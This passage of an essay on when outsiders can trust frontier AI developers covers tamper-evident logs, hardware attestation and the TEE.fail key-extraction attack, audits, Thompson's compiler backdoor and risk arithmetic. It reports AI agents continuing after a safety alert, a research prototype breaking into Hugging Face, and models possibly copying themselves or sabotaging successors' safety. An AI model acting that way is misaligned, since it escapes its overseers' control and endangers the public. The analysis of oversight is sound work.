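Some engineers hope to reduce this reliance on people with records or devices that a company can't secretly falsify. Tamper-evident logs are the most mature of these methods. Whenever a computer adds an entry to the log, it computes a hash, a short code that depends on the new entry and on the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company sends the latest hash to a regulator each day, it can't later change old entries without producing a mismatch. The regulator doesn't need to see the entries until there is a dispute.

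Web browsers have relied on public logs of this kind for years to expose fraudulent website certificates. AI developers could start using them now to record safety alerts, test results and decisions to override a warning. But someone at the company would still choose which events to record, unless a law or an auditor did, and the log would preserve false entries along with true ones.

Hardware attestation is a way to check what software a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads, and the chip signs the hash. A remote inspector can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved version. In principle, a developer could use this to show that a model was running with a particular monitor attached. The proof would cover only the machines the inspector knows about, and she would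 still need evidence that the monitor worked.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with such features, but they mainly protect customers who rent machines from someone else. A frontier developer or its cloud partner has the machines in its own buildings. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which a person with physical access to a server used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. That person could then forge attestations, including for systems that used Nvidia's chips. The manufacturers consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. Until that changes, attestation is better evidence that outside hackers haven't tampered with a system than that its owner hasn't, and outsiders also have to trust the chip maker to guard its keys.

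Compute accounting, which the stricter AI Assurance Levels use, can put an upper limit on the size of a hidden training run, but that limit becomes less reassuring as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a secret run too small to matter today could achieve in two years what now takes eight times as much computing power.

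An inspector also has to know whether a company has labelled its work correctly, because the company could describe training as ordinary service to customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training, and they would rerun short parts to see whether the fingerprints matched. A company that faked its record would have to make it match fingerprints it couldn't change. Nobody has shown that this works across a frontier developer's data centres. It would also need changes to the chips or their basic software, and inspectors who could handle model weights without leaking them.

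None of these methods makes anyone act on the result. A tamper-evident log at OpenAI would have preserved the alert of 27 June 2026 and the advice to let the test continue, so investigators could read them later, but it would not have stopped the agents.

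## When it is reasonable to trust a developer

Laws, boards and tamper-evident logs protect outsiders only if somebody acts on them. Writers on government faced the same problem when they asked how to keep citizens safe from their rulers. Their best-known answer was to design institutions as if everyone in charge were selfish. If that worked for AI, nobody would need to know whether a developer had good character.

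### Designing for selfish rulers

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defended the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. The writers he was following held that citizens whose only protection is their rulers' goodwill have no protection at all.

Hume thought it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but "false in fact", and gave two reasons for using it anyway. People behave worse in groups, because someone who serves his own party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore what everyone else thinks. An assembly also follows its majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the honest minority makes no difference.

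Hume's point about groups covers more than greed, because he thought people would go further to serve a party than to serve themselves. Employees who sincerely believe the world is safer with their company in the lead have a motive to excuse its lapses, and their colleagues are likely to agree with them. His point about majorities applies less well to a company, because a chief executive usually makes the final decision. Even so, the honesty of the other staff protects outsiders only if those staff can stop a bad decision.

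A further reason for the maxim is that bad rulers may do much more harm than good rulers do good, so a designer should plan for the worst case. This is probably the strongest reason to apply it to frontier developers. Many people could die if a careless company goes uninspected, which is far worse than the time a careful company would lose to an inspection.

In *The Federalist 51*, published in 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution, James Madison explained how selfish people could still govern tolerably. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", with each branch of government having both the power and a personal motive to resist the others. The members of one branch should have as little say as possible in who joins another, and should not control the pay of that branch's members.

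Most current arrangements for overseeing AI developers fall short of this. Developers choose their own assessors and can dismiss them. Anthropic's trustees appoint their successors, and Madison considered a self-appointed authority a "precarious security" because it might take the wrong side. He also doubted that an absolute veto was enough by itself, because its holder might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release.

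Madison made an exception for judges. Their work requires unusual qualifications, so he wanted them chosen by whatever method would find the best people, and he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. A similar exception might suit AI auditors, since so few people are qualified. A developer could help choose its auditor if it had no power to dismiss her.

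Applied to AI developers, the argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders lose little by treating a developer as selfish, even if it isn't.
2. Other people can see what the developer does, and have a motive to object when it misbehaves.
3. Somebody can check those people in turn, so that safety never depends on anyone's good character.

### Whether control drives out good will

The economist Bruno Frey argues that treating people as selfish does significant harm. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) argue that a constitution designed for knaves tends to crowd out civic virtue. People who did the right thing because they believed in it may stop caring once someone makes them do it. Osterloh and Frey extend the argument to companies in *Corporate Governance for Crooks*.

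The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of how many parents collected their children late at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. From the start of the fifth week until the start of the seventeenth, six centres chosen at random fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
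|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had not known how a centre might punish frequent lateness, and the fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst penalty. In that case, parents were late more often because they had learned that lateness was cheap, not because they had become less virtuous. Another explanation, closer to Frey's, is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher after hours, but came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

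The fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped the lateness. Other researchers later described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey, and fines made the respondents less willing to be late. Survey answers may differ from what people actually do, but the result is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a study of ten day-care centres.

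Other experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on the design of the incentive. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's other reasons for behaving well and, less often, strengthened them. A survey co-written by Frey concludes that the loss of good will can in specific cases outweigh the incentive's direct effect. In a laboratory experiment, Iris Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between.

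There is some sign of crowding out inside AI companies. Karnofsky, for example, has remarked that staff follow only the wording of rules they think are senseless. Small fines could also backfire, as they did at the Haifa centres, because a company as rich as Anthropic might treat California's maximum fine of $1 million as the price of a violation.

Frey's objection therefore still applies to small penalties and to rules that the people who have to follow them find pointless. It is much weaker against checks that only reveal facts, such as incident records that an outsider can read, because these do not turn misconduct into something a developer can pay for. It also does not show that outsiders should leave a developer unchecked when the possible harm is very large, since a much better chance of catching a dangerous mistake would be worth losing some of the leaders' good will.

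### Whether checks become rituals

The premise that outsiders can see what a developer does depends on how well they look. If audits often produce comfort rather than knowledge, as Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society*, outsiders may see very little. An organisation may set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or staff may shift their effort to whatever the auditors can count.

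A skilled team at an AI developer might write excellent risk reports while another team ran dangerous tests that the reports did not cover. Engineers might also train a model until it passed the tests that outsiders were known to use, without making it any safer outside those tests.

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values, and may add to it. The Gujarat experiment supports this, since auditors there began to report honestly once someone other than the audited firm chose them, paid them and repeated their measurements.

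An outsider can test whether an audit is only a ritual by asking whether a bad company would have got a different result. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it, so it would have approved a worse one too. METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning, so its agreement with the rest is some evidence that the rest is sound. Power's objection is a good reason to ignore audits that no company could fail, but not to abandon audits altogether.

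### Whether every check ends in trust

The remaining premise is that somebody can always check the checkers. The programmer Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how hard this is even for software, where an inspector can read every line. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson attacked the compiler in three steps:

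- He altered it so that whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user.
- Anyone who read the compiler's own source code would have noticed this. He therefore added a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler translated a new copy of itself, it put both alterations into the copy.
- He then deleted both from the source code. The working compiler continued to pass them on, although no source code anywhere contained a trace of them.

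Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from a program they have no reason to trust. At the start of his lecture, he suggested that it may be more important "to trust the people who wrote the software". Similarly, an AI auditor may read a developer's logs with care, but she relies on the software that wrote them, the chips that ran that software, and the companies that made both.

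*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a partial defence against Thompson's attack. The inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, the final product should match it exactly. An alteration would appear as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same one. The inspector still has to trust somebody, but an attacker would now have to corrupt both compilers in the same way.

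The same reasoning applies to auditors. If each of two auditors has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious problem, and they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent. If they use the same faulty method, or both fear losing access to the same developer, the chance that both miss it could be close to 10 per cent, and the second auditor then adds very little. Auditors who are independent of each other in this way are hard to find among the few people qualified to audit AI.

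Thompson's objection shows that safety sometimes has to depend on someone's character. Even Hume's account of the British constitution relied on some good character, because he thought the Crown could keep the House of Commons in check by handing out offices, "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". But not all trust is equally risky. Outsiders are much safer if several people with different interests would all have to fail before they were harmed than if they depend on one company's word.

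### How doubt about the developer limits confidence

If some trust is unavoidable, outsiders need to know how much difference their remaining doubt makes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to calculate this. When a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it really gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

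total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is also one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

They leave deliberate fraud aside. But a company's account of its own model could be wrong because the company made a mistake or because it was dishonest, so "unreliable" has to cover both. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000. An outsider thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the account is reliable, and that the risk is 1 in 50 if it is not. For her, the total risk is:

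(0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.001095, or about 11 in 10,000

More than nine-tenths of the outsider's risk estimate comes from the possibility that the developer's account is unreliable. If the developer made its model so safe that its own estimate fell to zero, hers would still be 10 in 10,000. Further safety work could not reassure her much unless she had more reason to believe the developer.

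Someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer's assurance is wrong without accusing the developer of lying. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. A developer judging its own product under commercial pressure is probably less reliable than a typical scientist.

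A technology can also be safe when the argument for its safety is flawed. An influential analysis estimated that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States had a less than two in a billion chance per year of creating an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion. The collider was apparently safe all along, but its operators had relied on a flawed argument.

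The figure of 1 in 50 is the hardest part of the developer example to justify. If the risk from an unreliable developer were only 1 in 500, the total would be about 2 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues argue that when a developer claims a very low risk, an error in its account is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because nearly every alternative to the claimed figure is higher.

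An audit can reduce the doubt. Suppose an auditor passes every developer whose account is reliable and catches 80 per cent of those whose accounts are unreliable. Out of 1,000 developers like the one above, she passes all 950 reliable ones and 10 of the 50 unreliable ones. A developer that passes therefore has about a 1 per cent chance (10 in 960) of being unreliable, and the total risk is about 3 in 10,000.

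| Share of unreliable accounts that the auditor catches | Total risk if the developer passes |
|---|---|
| None | 11 in 10,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10 in 10,000 |
| 50 per cent | 6 in 10,000 |
| 80 per cent | 3 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

An audit that has become a formality belongs near the top of this table, however long its report. Without any audit, the outsider would have to be 99 per cent sure that the developer was reliable to reach the same 3 in 10,000. A second auditor who also caught 80 per cent would lower the risk to about 1.4 in 10,000 if her failures were independent of the first auditor's, but would leave it at 3 in 10,000 if both missed exactly the same accounts.

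These lower figures apply only to developers that pass. The auditor fails 40 of the 1,000, and each of those 40 poses a risk of 1 in 50. If they all carry on regardless, the average risk across all 1,000 is still 11 in 10,000, so the public knows which companies to worry about but is no safer.

### When reputation keeps a company honest

A company might correct a dangerous fault even without a regulator if ignoring the fault would lose it customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when this motive is strong enough. It assumes that no court enforces promises, that managers care only about money, and that if a company cheats one customer, all the others find out and leave.

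Even under these conditions, a company keeps its promises only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the immediate gain. A company that charges just enough to cover its costs, and could recover all of those costs by closing, has no future profits to lose, so it will cheat. Customers therefore have to pay more than cost for a promise they can rely on, and competition that drives prices down to cost can make promises less reliable.

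Suppose customers' trust is worth $10 million a year to a developer, and the developer values a dollar of profit in any year at 0.9 times a dollar the year before. Losing that trust from next year onwards would cost it $9 million + $8.1 million + $7.29 million and so on, a total of $90 million (10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1).

The developer could gain $40 million by secretly skipping some safety tests and releasing a model early. If outsiders detect 30 per cent of such breaches, the expected cost is $27 million, so a company that cares only about money will skip the tests. If they detect 60 per cent, the expected cost is $54 million, and the company will run the tests. The expected cost equals the gain when outsiders detect about 44 per cent of breaches.

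In a race, a company that expects a rival to take its market soon has little reason to protect future profits that it may never earn.

| How much next year's profit counts | Cost of losing trust | Expected cost at 30 per cent detection | Expected cost at 60 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $90 million | $27 million | $54 million |
| 0.8 | $40 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| 0.7 | $23 million | $7 million | $14 million |

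At 0.8, even certain detection would only just cancel the gain of $40 million. At 0.7 it would not be enough, and the company would behave only if it also faced a penalty or had a conscience. A race may also increase the gain from cutting corners, because an early release is worth more when rivals are close behind. A developer's good record from calmer years is then a poor guide to how it will act, even if its leaders are the same.

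Most managers care about honesty to some extent, and this can make up for imperfect detection. Suppose that breaking the promise would trouble the developer's leaders as much as losing $15 million. If they weight the future at 0.9 and a breach has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, breaking the promise would cost them the equivalent of $42 million in all, so they would keep it.

Now suppose that a clumsy inspection scheme raises detection to 40 per cent, but persuades the leaders that safety is the inspectors' job, so that their own reluctance falls to $2 million. A breach now costs them $38 million, and they break the promise. At 60 per cent detection, they would keep it even if they felt no reluctance at all. In an experiment by Bohnet, Frey and Huck, people likewise behaved worst when enforcement was moderate. Regulators who expect their checks to weaken a company's good will should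 therefore make them strong enough to replace it.

Reputation probably does less for AI safety than Klein and Leffler's model implies. In their model, customers learn a product's quality by using it, but the victims of an AI accident may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers who like an AI system may also keep using it after it has harmed somebody else.

### Conditions for reasonable trust

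The reputation example fits Russell Hardin's view that people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue. Together with the risk calculation, his view suggests when outsiders can reasonably take a developer's word. Trust is more reasonable the more of these conditions hold:

- The developer's interests are aligned with theirs, so it would gain little by letting them down.
- It expects to deal with them repeatedly, and cares about those later dealings.
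- They would probably find out if it broke its word.
- They could reverse the harm.
- No better check is available at a reasonable cost.

Aligned interests reduce the $40 million temptation, repeated dealings increase the $90 million at stake, and the chance of detection determines how much of that the company expects to lose. If harm is reversible, outsiders can recover from misjudging a developer and learn from the mistake before more is at stake. The condition about better checks follows from the audit example. Someone who could cut a serious risk from 11 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 at modest cost is careless to take the developer's word instead.

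A lack of better checks does not by itself make it reasonable to trust a developer. If a river has only one bridge, that gives a traveller no reason to think the bridge is sound. She may have to use it anyway, or she may be able to turn back. Similarly, a government that can't check a developer's claim may be able to forbid the activity until it can.

The list of conditions omits good will because outsiders can seldom observe it. They can still raise their 95 per cent estimate that the developer is reliable when they have evidence of good will, such as a costly signal. The conditions matter most when such evidence is thin or concerns a different kind of promise.

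### Three cases

The conditions give different answers for different claims by the same company.

| | A chatbot's minor faults | A safeguard against biological misuse | An unreleased model used inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned interests | Mostly, because annoyed customers leave | Partly, because a disaster could ruin the company but would mainly hurt other people | Weakly, because the company gains speed while outsiders share the risk |
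| Repeated dealings | Every day | Yes, but a single failure could be catastrophic | Outsiders do not deal with the model at all |
| Detectable breach | Usually | Partly | Seldom |
| Reversible harm | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| Better check | Users can compare rival products | Experts can test the safeguard in confidence | Assessors can work inside the company, if it lets them |

If a developer says its new chatbot makes fewer mistakes in everyday arithmetic, it is reasonable to take the company's word without an audit. Users will soon notice if the claim is false, they can switch to a rival, and most of them will have lost only a little time. But outside tests would be worth the trouble for faults that users enjoy. A chatbot that flatters people may keep its customers because of the flattery, so the company's interests no longer match theirs.

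A developer might also say that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The company would suffer if this were false, but nobody could undo an epidemic, and liability deters too little when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Outsiders can attack a released model's safeguards and report what gets through, but they can't easily tell whether a patient criminal has already succeeded.

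In this case, specialists can test the safeguards and read the developer's evidence without publishing it, so outsiders should not accept the claim on any company's word alone. They can reasonably accept secrecy about details that would help an attacker, as long as qualified people whom the company does not control have seen those details and can say publicly whether they were satisfied. If a developer refuses such a review without a good reason, outsiders should trust its account less.

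The case for trust is weakest when a developer says it can safely use an unreleased model for its own research. Such a model can help the company overtake its rivals, so competitive pressure is strongest here. Customers don't use the model, so they can't notice its faults. Even the company may not notice them in time. OpenAI did not when its research prototype broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a model copied itself elsewhere or sabotaged the safety of its successors, the harm might be irreversible.

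Assessors working inside the company are the best check available on internal models, and METR's access at Anthropic shows that a developer can allow this. But a developer can also withdraw that access, and the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI shows how much can depend on its scope. Where no outsider has such access, the public can only estimate how reliable the developer is. People would need to be 99 per cent sure of the developer's account to bring the risk in the earlier example down to 3 in 10,000. Hardly anyone outside a company has grounds for that much confidence about a model they have never seen.
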